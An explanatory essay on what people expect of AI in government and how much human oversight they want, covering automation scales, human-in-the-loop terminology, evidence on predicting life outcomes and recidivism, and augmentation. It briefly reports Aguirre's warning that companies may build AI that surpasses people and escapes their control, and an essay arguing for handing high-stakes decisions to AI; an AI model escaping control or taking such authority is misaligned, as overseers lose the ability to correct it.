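# What people expect of AI in government, and how much human oversight they want

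## What roles do people expect AI to play in government, and how much authority goes with each?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in government means ministries, agencies, courts and legislatures using computer systems for work that otherwise takes human judgement, such as sorting applications, summarising evidence, forecasting demand or working out who qualifies for a payment. Some of these systems only answer questions from the public, others recommend a decision to an official, and some make the decision. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a 2023 British government white paper saw little need for human oversight of chatbots, but described a healthcare triage system as making its recommendations to a person.

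People disagree about how good AI will become at the work of government and about how much authority it should have. Their views on the first question are a weaker guide to their views on the second than they seem. People who think AI will be hopeless at the work don't necessarily want it kept out, and those who think it will be brilliant don't necessarily want it in charge.

### Three expectations

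An expectation is a belief about what AI will be able to do. People who expect a useless tool believe AI will do public work too badly or unreliably to be worth using. People who expect a human aid believe it will do parts of the work well, but that a competent official will still judge the whole case better. People who expect a superhuman guide believe it will judge public questions better than any official, committee or cabinet can.

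These are claims about competence, and evidence could in principle settle them task by task. The same person may think AI is hopeless at telling whether a witness is lying, useful for summarising a long medical file, and already better than any human at spotting that forty claims share one bank account. The claims also need a date, because someone who finds today's systems useless may still expect a superhuman guide in twenty years.

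The labels "aid" and "guide" are a little misleading because they sound like jobs. A person who calls AI an aid might be expressing an expectation about what it can do or a preference about what it should be allowed to do.

### Ability, permission, authority and practice

People often conflate four questions when they argue about AI in government: what AI will be able to do, what people should allow it to do, what authority it has on paper (in the statute, contract or staff manual), and how thoroughly officials check its output day to day.

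Two essays make similar forecasts of AI's competence but differ on how much authority it should have. *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, posted online in June 2024, looks forward to better governance than people have achieved alone. It argues for augmentation, in which AI helps officials or representatives decide, and says that AI tools and responsible human leaders should strengthen each other rather than the tools simply replacing the leaders. Teams would have to rely on designated decision-support systems where deception or misconduct is most likely, and AI "watchers" might eventually keep officials and other machines honest. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues for delegation, in which AI decides in place of officials or representatives. It predicts that AI is likely to be much smarter than people, better at making decisions and more virtuous,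 and concludes that people should hand over most high-stakes decisions to it.

Low ability does not rule out authority either. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a mediocre system can safely run by itself on a simple, well-defined task, while a very capable one can be required to consult its user before every action. For example, a program that calculates the penalty on a late tax return doesn't need much intelligence, and few people would want an official to approve each sum.

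Some objections to AI in government don't depend on how capable it is. *AI in Government*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, discusses the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency and argues that the problem is the aims of the people behind the technology, regardless of what the technology can do. Someone who reasons this way could come to see AI as far more capable without becoming more willing to give it authority.

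*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two everyday senses of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the capacity to operate without outside help, as a Roomba does when it vacuums a room. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control. The paper's example is the Mars Rover, which had little of this freedom because NASA's engineers kept it under tight control. The three expectations are mostly about something like self-sufficiency, while the disagreement about authority is about self-directedness, which an engineer can increase or reduce without changing the machine's abilities.

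Formal authority can also differ from checking in practice. An official who must click "approve" before any decision goes out has complete power over the system on paper, but if the official clicks without any real judgement, *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) would not count it as oversight. Nor does a system's capability alone determine how much autonomy people give it. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in use, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let the agent proceed without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom. Those users were programmers choosing for themselves, so the figure does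 not apply directly to a benefits office, where rules determine how much autonomy a system gets.

People can answer no to a survey question such as "Would you trust an AI to decide a benefit claim?" for different reasons. They may expect the AI to make errors. They may expect it to make fewer errors than a human would and still think that a person should decide. Or they may accept the system but doubt that the agency would ever check it.

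### The ten levels of automation

A level of oversight is the division of a decision between a person and an AI system, anywhere from advice only to full control by the system. The best-known scale of such levels comes from the sea bed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots were not available for that work, and the two engineers said as much. They wanted a way to describe the options in between, where a computer takes over some of the operator's work and leaves the rest. Later authors condensed the original three-page table to ten lines, which run roughly as follows:

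1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. The computer cuts the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time for a veto, then goes ahead.
7. The computer acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and reports if the person asks.
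9. The computer acts, and reports if it judges a report worthwhile.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Up to level 4, the machine only provides information. At level 5 it also carries out the action, but only if a person approves. From level 7 up, nobody can stop the machine before it acts, and the levels differ only in what the person is told about the action.

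Baum, a philosopher of computing, and Laux, a legal scholar, argue that the important break falls between levels 5 and 6, although the scale presents it as just another step. At level 5, no output takes effect until a person approves it, whereas at level 6 the process runs unless a person vetoes it. If that person fails to respond because they are ill, distracted or overloaded, the machine's proposals take effect at level 6 but not at level 5.

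Even at the lower levels of the scale, a computer can have more power than the numbers suggest. Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power if a computer draws up the short list and the official has no other way of learning what the options were. A minister who freely picks one of three plans has decided rather little if the system discarded a fourth. They also object that the scale mixes different kinds of activity, such as fetching options, choosing, acting and reporting, and ranks them as if they were amounts of one thing. Finally, they note that the functions in the 1978 table include requesting, selecting, approving, starting and telling, but not stopping, although level 6 makes no sense unless someone is watching and able to stop the machine.

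Later readers are partly to blame for this. The original title limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step", so level 10 meant full autonomy over one step, not a machine in charge of an institution. Sheridan later expressed some surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels.

### Stages and roles

In 2000 Sheridan revised the scheme with two other human factors researchers, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. They split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. An agency might let software collect wage records and medical reports unaided and test them against the rules, leave the choice entirely to an official, and then have the software send the payment. This system is close to level 10 at three stages and close to level 1 at choosing the action, the stage that people argue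 about. Calling it "automated" or "advisory" without naming the stage therefore tells readers little.

Johnson and colleagues argue that this refinement has a limit because the stages depend on one another. An official who no longer gathers the records will know the case less well when choosing, so automating the first stage changes the third, even though the third stage's official level of automation stays the same.

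Both schemes were for machines that perform a bounded task. Feng and colleagues wrote theirs for AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser. They define autonomy as how far a designer intends the agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after the role left to the user.

- **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. If it volunteers a suggestion, it waits for approval before acting on it.
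- **Collaborator.** User and agent share the planning and the tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any moment.
- **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for knowledge and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no means of taking direct control.
- **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it hits an obstacle, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent.
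- **Observer.** The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch.

To illustrate the scale, Feng and colleagues keep the model, its tools, its computer and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same, and change only the user's role. The example shows, at least on paper, that someone decides how much authority an AI has, and that capability alone doesn't determine it. They also distinguish an agent's autonomy from the range of things it can act on. An agent with only a calculator might run all day unsupervised, while one with many tools might stop constantly for instructions. In a ministry, the equivalent questions are whether anyone watches the system, and whether it can only read a file or can also move money.

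The term "approver" can mislead, because in Feng and colleagues' scheme an approver sees only the decisions that the agent or an earlier instruction has marked as needing consent. The agent therefore has to recognise which decisions are consequential, a problem that Feng and colleagues list as open.

The five roles are already used in risk management. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives organisations, including public bodies, a method for sorting their AI agents by risk. It rates the operator and collaborator levels as low risk, consultant and approver as medium, and observer as high. Supervision is only one of the twelve dimensions it scores. Others include whether anyone can undo the action and the scale of the harm it could cause. A high score on any one dimension puts the whole system in the top tier, so an agent whose actions nobody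 can reverse belongs in that tier however closely people supervise it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Laws and official guidance mostly use simpler terms. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system decides and acts, and no person reviews the decision or can readily reverse it. An advisory system, which only makes recommendations, also keeps a human in the loop in the broad sense, because a person makes every decision.

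*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets the objectives and reviews results in bulk. Approving each decision is slow and can turn into rubber-stamping when cases pile up. Watching the system depends on vigilance, which fades. Bulk review can handle many cases but finds harm to individuals late. The paper proposes combining the three kinds of oversight according to the stakes, for instance by requiring individual approval above a certain sum or when the person affected is vulnerable.

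Baum and Laux refine these terms according to when a human can correct the system. A supervisor at a live dashboard can stop a decision as it is being made. An auditor who reads the week's log can only improve later decisions. Someone who sets limits before the system runs, and revises them in light of results, shapes what it may do without seeing individual cases. All three are "on the loop" in their scheme, but only the supervisor can intervene in a claimant's own case. They also argue that having a human in the loop is not always safer. A trained supervisor with the time and power to intervene may protect people better than an official who approves everything, and the legal duties of oversight in Europe depend partly on this point.

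*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where the human prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises grave actions; and machine learning, where the human supplies feedback that trains the model. The phrase can therefore describe both someone labelling photographs and someone authorising a missile. Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the metaphor for decision systems. They argue that a robot arm has a real loop, because signals come in from sensors, commands go back out to motors, and an operator can join the circuit, while a decision on a loan or a visa has no such return path. Worse, being "kept in the loop" in ordinary speech means receiving information without being expected to act. An agency can exploit the ambiguity and advertise human control when a person is only copied in. Wilson and colleagues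 call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing.

That criticism seems right about the slogan but less damaging to the underlying distinction. Whether a decision can take effect without a person's consent is a factual question about any system, and we can answer it using the gate-and-switch version of the terms, without the idea of a loop.

### Two axes instead of one line

On every scale so far, more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this is a mistake, one he also made in an earlier textbook, and that it has narrowed designers' imaginations. He puts automation on one axis and human control on the other, which gives four regions.

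Shneiderman usually wants designers to aim for both high human control and high automation. A surgical robot has both, because its complex machinery lets the surgeon make finer cuts in places that hands cannot easily reach. Bicycles and pianos have high human control and low automation, and people like them that way. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because there is no time to ask a person. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both.

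He warns against both too much automation and too much human control. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX were so sure of its automatic flight-control system that the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control can also kill, so an aircraft's reverse thrusters will not engage until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground.

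Shneiderman's two axes fit an official's work as a whole rather well. Software that finds every relevant record and flags contradictions can leave a caseworker with more command of a claim than they had with a paper file. For a single yes-or-no decision, the trade-off returns, because either the refusal can go out without the caseworker's consent or it cannot, and no design can give both the machine and the human the final say. The single line describes that decisive step, as its inventors said it did. Shneiderman's evidence consists of examples, mostly physical devices whose user is also the person in control, which a benefit claimant is not.

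### One claim at five settings

In this imaginary example, a warehouse worker with a damaged spine applies to an agency for disability benefit. The table shows what happens to the claim in five settings, with the nearest of the ten levels in brackets. The software is the same and equally accurate in every setting, and only the authority the agency gives it changes.

| Setting | Who proposes? | Who decides? | Who can stop it? | Who is told? | Who answers for an error? |
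|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request (2–3) | The caseworker, using options from the system | The caseworker | The caseworker, by ignoring the advice | The claimant, by the caseworker | The caseworker and the agency |
| Recommendation (4) | The system | The caseworker | The caseworker, by deciding otherwise | The caseworker first, then the claimant | The caseworker for the decision; the agency for the tool |
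| Approval: human in the loop (5) | The system, as a finished decision | The caseworker, by a yes or no | The caseworker, by withholding approval | The caseworker before it takes effect, then the claimant | The caseworker who signed; the agency for the system |
| Veto: human on the loop (6) | The system | The system, unless a supervisor steps in | The supervisor, until the time runs out | The supervisor before it takes effect, then the claimant | The agency; the supervisor for careless watching |
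| Full control (8–10) | The system | The system | Nobody, readily | The claimant; officials perhaps, if they ask | The agency in name; no official took the decision |

The last column shows where responsibility would most naturally fall. A country's law may put it elsewhere.

When the system gives advice on request, the caseworker asks which medical reports bear on the claim and what awards the rules permit, then reasons from there. The system can still influence the result by leaving out the surgeon's letter, which the caseworker may never know existed. When the system makes a recommendation, it proposes refusal and gives reasons, but the caseworker still has to write a decision, which requires some view of the claimant's spinal condition and the rules. When the caseworker's role is approval, the system has already written the refusal letter, and one click sends it. Legally little has changed,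 since a human still decides, but agreeing now takes much less work than disagreeing.

If a person must act before a decision goes out, a neglected claim sits in a queue, which is bad for a worker who would have been awarded the benefit. Once staff have only a veto, a neglected claim goes out as the system wrote it, which is good for the worker if the system granted the benefit but may be disastrous if it refused. An agency could sensibly let awards go out unless someone objects and hold every refusal until a caseworker has approved it.

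The table omits level 7, which falls between a veto and full control. At this level, the system issues the decision and then tells a supervisor. A human is still usefully on the loop if the supervisor can restore a benefit the next morning, but the system effectively has full control if a correction takes months of procedure. A right of appeal can be similarly limited, because it brings a person back into the case only if the claimant knows about it and has the strength to use it, and the claimant goes without the money in the meantime.

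None of the scales includes a role for the claimant. Operator, approver and supervisor are all roles within the agency, and "the user" in the scheme of Feng and colleagues is whoever asked the agent to do the work. Wilson and colleagues remark that people rarely use the phrase "in the loop" for those affected by the decision. This omission is serious in government because the worker in the example cannot choose to deal with another state instead.

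Accuracy alone does not determine how much authority people will accept AI having. Legitimacy, the acceptance of a decision as rightly made, can rest on three grounds. Input legitimacy comes from who had a say, as when an elected parliament, answerable to claimants among others, wrote the rules for a disability benefit. Throughput legitimacy comes from how the decision was made, including whether anyone heard the claimant's side, gave reasons and treated like cases alike. Output legitimacy comes from how good the result is, such as whether the benefit goes to people with disabling injuries and not to others. An agency that stopped requiring human approval and let AI decide claims might gain output legitimacy, because awards would be quicker and more accurate, but lose throughput legitimacy, because no person had listened to the claimant. People who agree on how accurate the system is could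 therefore still disagree about whether it should make the decision.

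## Why do some people expect AI to be useless in government?

Some people who expect AI to be useless may think it cannot do the work. They may think, for instance, that a score for a defendant's "criminality" based on a photograph means nothing. Others may think AI does the work no better than a simple rule, and that an agency could get the same results from a short checklist at almost no cost.

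A researcher can test the belief that a system doesn't work at all by comparing its output with chance, but testing the belief that it isn't worth buying requires comparing it with the cheapest alternative, such as a simple rule. A system can fail that second comparison and still do better than the officials who do the work now, because simple rules sometimes do better than people too.

### Systems that people assume to work

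Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that even AI's critics take for granted that it works. The paper calls this the functionality assumption. For example, an audit of hiring software may check whether it selects enough applicants from protected groups but not whether it selects good employees. To challenge the assumption, the researchers took a database of more than 800 incidents, kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them by cause.

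Some of the tasks given to AI are impossible. No plausible link exists between a person's face and a tendency to commit crimes, so better engineering won't produce a working detector. According to Raji and colleagues, predictive policing is impossible for a more practical reason. It needs accurate data on where and when crimes happen, but police records partly reflect where officers patrolled and which victims came forward.

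Other failures had more ordinary causes. In Idaho, engineers built a formula for disability support on records so faulty that they had to discard two-thirds of them. A search engine that could not handle negation returned a list of things not to do in response to a question about seizures. The start-up ScaleFactor sold automated bookkeeping that human accountants were mostly doing by hand. The collection shows the many ways a system can fail, but since it includes only failures, it can't show how often they happen.

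In *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower argument against predictive AI, which forecasts what a particular person will do or what will happen to them. They call the progress of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) genuine and remarkable, though they think the products are immature and unreliable. Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* quotes their verdict that predictive AI doesn't work today and "will likely never work". In an interview with Princeton Engineering, Kapoor gave the example of hiring tools said to predict job performance from a 30-second video.

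The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go much further. In *The AI Con* (2025), they call "AI" a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation, including automated decisions on bail or benefits, image matching, recommendations, transcription and text generation. They argue that grouping these together lets the fluency of chatbots make a system that scores benefit claimants seem more capable. *Beyond the Hype*, their summary of the book, explains that people understand language by imagining what the speaker meant, so they imagine a mind behind a chatbot's text when there is none. A chatbot can therefore seem fit to allocate government services, even though that job depends on the thought behind the words and the relationships between the people involved.

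They also make a political argument: AI serves those who want to cut public services, and powerful people will keep getting help from humans while everyone else gets the imitation. This could be true even if the imitation were quite good, so it isn't really an argument about ability. Results from 2026 bear directly on their claim about ability, which is that text generators only appear to reason.

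### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known evidence that complex prediction adds little to a simple rule comes from a contest run by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) and reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Researchers tried to predict how life would turn out for families in a long-running study of children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000. The study included extra families with unmarried parents. Interviewers had collected thousands of facts about each family at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9.

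The 160 teams had to use those facts to predict six outcomes at age 15. Three were yes-or-no events: a layoff, job training and an eviction. The organisers withheld part of the age-15 data and scored every entry against it, so a team could not score well by fitting its model to answers it had seen.

The best predictions were not very accurate, and were only slightly better than a benchmark that used four variables chosen by an expert in the field. The error depended strongly on which family a team was trying to predict and only weakly on the technique, so the teams tended to do badly on the same families.

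For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study to find out why life outcomes are hard to predict. They point to events that happen between the last measurement and the outcome. For example, a file that ends at age 9 can't include an accident at age 12.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what such contests can prove, accepts that predictions about people's lives are very likely to be poor with the data typically available, particularly for young people and marginalised groups. Social services work with many people in these groups. The paper also points out that larger datasets or better information might still make some outcomes predictable, so the contests don't show that lives are inherently unpredictable.

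### COMPAS and the untrained public

Courts in the United States use scoring tools to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. One of the most widely used is COMPAS, a commercial product that draws on 137 features of each defendant. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared its predictions with those of people recruited online, most of whom had little or no experience of criminal justice. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, which included details such as age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and judged whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

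The participants were right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. About 48 per cent of the defendants reoffended, so someone who always predicted that a defendant would not reoffend would have been right about 52 per cent of the time. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple linear formula with two features did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got similar results: people were right 64 per cent of the time, COMPAS 65 per cent and their own standard statistical model 68 per cent. But they suspected that the design had raised people's scores. Participants saw only the most useful facts, and after each answer they learned whether they had been right, which a judge usually doesn't.

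So the researchers tried three more sets of cases, and the algorithms were more accurate than people in all of them. In one set, where only 11 per cent of defendants were later arrested for a violent crime, COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time. People were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and 60 per cent without it, because they kept overestimating the risk. COMPAS's result is less impressive than it sounds, since predicting that nobody would be arrested for a violent crime would have been just as accurate.

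A better test is whether a tool ranks the offenders who go back to prison above those who don't. In another of the datasets, the half of offenders whom participants rated riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who went back to prison, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from picking at random. The half that an established checklist rated riskiest contained 74 per cent, and the half that the researchers' own model rated riskiest contained 80 per cent.

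The claim that a simple rule can match an elaborate product is fairly well supported, but the claim that untrained people can match it holds only under the conditions that Dressel and Farid chose. Someone persuaded by the success of simple rules has a reason to want a cheap checklist in court rather than to want judges to rely on instinct. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht makes a similar point against Narayanan and Kapoor in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, arguing that people are also biased and inconsistent and that the useful comparison is with the system already in place. None of the people in these recidivism experiments were judges, though, so the experiments don't settle how a court's present practice would compare.

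### Dropping a machine after it errs

Some distrust of AI has little to do with how well it performs. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave people a choice between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. People who had seen the algorithm at work were especially reluctant to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The paper attributes this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. "Algorithm aversion" now generally means rejecting a machine's advice when the same advice from a person would be acceptable.

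These results are consistent with the Fragile Families Challenge, even though Dietvorst and colleagues start from research in which algorithms forecast better than people. An algorithm's forecast can be more accurate than a person's, no more accurate than a four-variable formula's, and still wrong much of the time.

Aversion to algorithms probably contributes to the expectation that AI will be useless in government. A faulty benefits system can wrong thousands of people at once and make the news, while individual caseworkers' mistakes are scattered across thousands of files. But the experiments measured what people chose, and someone may reject an algorithm even while believing it is more accurate. Judging a machine more harshly can also be rational, because a caseworker's mistake may happen only once, whereas software with a faulty rule will repeat its error in every similar case until someone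 fixes it.

People also seem to object partly to having no say. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that they don't consider the forecasts worthless.

### What AI can do in 2026

The view that AI is useless in general is now hard to defend. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) lists AI results from that year, including OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. It also lists ten other mathematical results from OpenAI and two from Anthropic in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. The essay still rated the AI models of the time well below experienced academic mathematicians.

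AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model is a parlour trick. In Bender and Hanna's explanation, the human reader supplies the missing meaning, but a reader can't make a faulty proof valid or a broken program run by reading meaning into it.

Their advice to ask exactly what is being automated is sounder. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is no evidence that a bail score works, nor does a bad bail score give any reason to think a chatbot can't summarise a case file. Everything needed to prove a theorem is in principle available at the start, and a computer can check the answer at once, but whether a family will face eviction in six years depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

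### Predicting individual lives in 2025 and 2026

Prediction of this kind has improved much less. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) returned to the Fragile Families data and tried to predict 484 outcomes, rather than six, at age 15. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and scored the results with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average for everyone.

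The median score was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a one-variable formula was 0.01. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as household income (0.53) and the teenager's height (about 0.6). For height, though, a formula using only sex and height percentile at age 9 did almost as well as the winning model.

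Cantrell and colleagues acknowledge that government agencies often have records on far more people and predict weeks or months ahead, which should be easier than predicting six years ahead. But agencies usually know less about each person, and the world has changed since their models' training data were collected.

In a Dutch contest to test whether more data would help, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*). Some teams used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and others used government registers covering about six million people. The organisers scored entries with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the people who had a child and wrongly names fewer who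 didn't.

The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. The difference shrinks after adjusting for how common births were in each group, but the register models never scored higher. Of the people the best register model predicted would have a child, only 55 per cent did. A language model fine-tuned on the registers scored 0.57, slightly below an older method based on decision trees.

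The best models scored about three times as high as a formula using basic demographic facts such as age, partnership and education. But a formula using only people's stated intentions about whether and when to have children scored 0.64, higher than most of the survey entries. An agency might therefore be able to predict what people will do by asking them about their plans.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score anyone could get on the survey. They simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions were fully known, and only contraceptive failure and the biology of conception and pregnancy were left to chance. The best possible score was between 0.86 and 0.94. Chance therefore limits how accurate predictions can be, but the entries had not reached that limit.

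More encouraging results come from language models trained on life histories. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the records of about 65,000 people in a German household survey as sequences of events in ordinary words, then trained a language model on them. The model correctly predicted both the next event and the person's age at the time in 35.3 per cent of cases, against 15.0 per cent for the best conventional method. Most of the gain was in timing, as the model predicted the type of event correctly in 61.6 per cent of cases, against 58.2 per cent. Some of these events are also easy to predict, since almost everyone who starts military service later leaves it.

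*Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) reports another favourable result, based on essays by people born in Britain in 1958. It suggests that free text contains information that forms don't capture, though schooling has changed considerably since that generation was at school.

Much of the discouraging evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Matthew Salganik, a sociologist at Princeton, co-wrote the original Fragile Families paper, the interview study, the 484-outcome study and the Dutch paper. Narayanan also co-wrote the original Fragile Families paper, and Kapoor co-wrote the Dutch paper. This overlap matters less than it might because both contests were open to outsiders who had good reason to prove the organisers wrong.

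More seriously, none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The Dutch contest took place in 2024, and Cantrell and colleagues left out the newest methods. The claim "will likely never work" therefore goes beyond the evidence. The evidence supports a narrower sceptical claim, that forecasts of what will happen to a particular person years ahead are still poor on the data researchers have tried, and that complicated models often add little to a well-chosen simple one.

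How much the failures of life prediction matter to a government depends on the job. Deciding whether a warehouse worker's damaged spine qualifies for disability benefit depends mostly on present facts and written rules, so those failures are little evidence of how well AI would do it. Bail and child protection do involve forecasts. Even there, a weak forecast may be good enough to decide which offenders a probation officer should visit first, though far too weak to justify keeping one of them in prison.

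## Why do others expect an aid that leaves people in charge?

People who expect AI to be an aid think even imperfect software can help an official who still judges the whole case. This expectation is much older than today's AI, and some of those who argue hardest for this role don't expect humans to stay more capable than machines.

### From symbiosis to "normal technology"

In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. To compare six experiments, he spent several hours converting their measurements to a common form, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), he proposed that computers take over this clerical work, while people set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare situations that no programmer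 had foreseen.

Licklider thought the partnership would probably be temporary. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much problem solving of military significance on their own before 1980. That left about 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that it might be 10 or 500. He also described a less attractive arrangement, in which designers tried to automate a whole system and fell short. The people who remained did whatever the machine couldn't, and were there "more to help than to be helped".

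Engelbart (1962) gave the idea its usual name, augmentation, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office. In a version published the next year, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, he defined it as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. A system that clears a backlog while its operators understand less and less of the work does not meet that definition.

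Narayanan and Kapoor, the sceptics about predictive AI, made the best-known recent case for expecting an aid in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building a product, and the slow process of organisations learning to use it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners rebuilt them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control throughout, and more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

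The physicist Anthony Aguirre also wants AI to remain a tool, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) expects companies to build AI that surpasses people and escapes their control unless governments stop them. He warns against combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. "Tool AI" may have one or two of these properties, but never all three at full strength. An agency could use a highly intelligent but narrow system to detect fraud, or a general assistant that waits for instructions. Aguirre leaves open building something more like a wise benefactor later, if humanity deliberately chooses to.

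Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be an aid that leaves people in charge, while Aguirre mainly wants it to be one. They also recommend conflicting policies. Aguirre wants hard legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject attempts to restrict who can have powerful AI, because they think such limits concentrate power in a few hands and leave society less able to recover from shocks.

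### Who controls the aid?

An aid makes its user more powerful, so its effect depends largely on who that user is. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, apply this to legislatures. If members' offices use AI mainly to turn the party leadership's positions into bills and speeches, the members hand power to the leadership. But a member becomes more independent by using AI to draft legislation that would otherwise need a lobbyist's help, or to take in what thousands of constituents have written.

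Schneier and Sanders make a similar point about Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, which in 2025 introduced a scheme that pays vendors to use AI to quickly reject requests for "wasteful" treatment. The same technology could be used to quickly approve necessary treatment. They are open to a judge choosing an AI model as a personal tool, but they worry about one company's product becoming standard throughout the judiciary.

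They would prefer a trustworthy tool under the legislator's exclusive control, but few legislators have one. In 2025 the British Parliament ran a pilot in which some MPs used Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, to summarise reports and correspondence, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*. Microsoft designs Copilot and can change it. Other MPs use ChatGPT, including Labour's Mike Reader, who receives more than 500 emails a week and uses it for casework. He says he gives it none of his constituents' personal data and that a human should always have the final say over what goes out.

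Figures on legislators' own use are incomplete. Schneier and Sanders report that by the end of 2024 a fifth of US state legislative staff used AI and another two-fifths were considering it. In Britain, PoliticsHome counted uses of "I rise to speak", a phrase that Reader regards as a sign of ChatGPT. It appeared 601 times in Parliament's official record in roughly the first eight months of 2025, up from 227 in the same months of 2023. The increase suggests that AI drafts are common, but members used the phrase long before chatbots existed, so the count can't show how many speeches AI wrote.

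Some MPs doubt that the aid saves work. Labour's Charlotte Nichols said that having staff check everything AI produced sounded like "more work, not less". Noah Law, who uses AI for research, found that the extra checks sometimes made a task take longer.

### Do people decide better with AI?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations.

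Adding AI tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was better. In one experiment on telling apart images of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Combinations also tended to lose accuracy in tasks that involved choosing between options and did relatively better at creating content, though far fewer experiments covered content creation.

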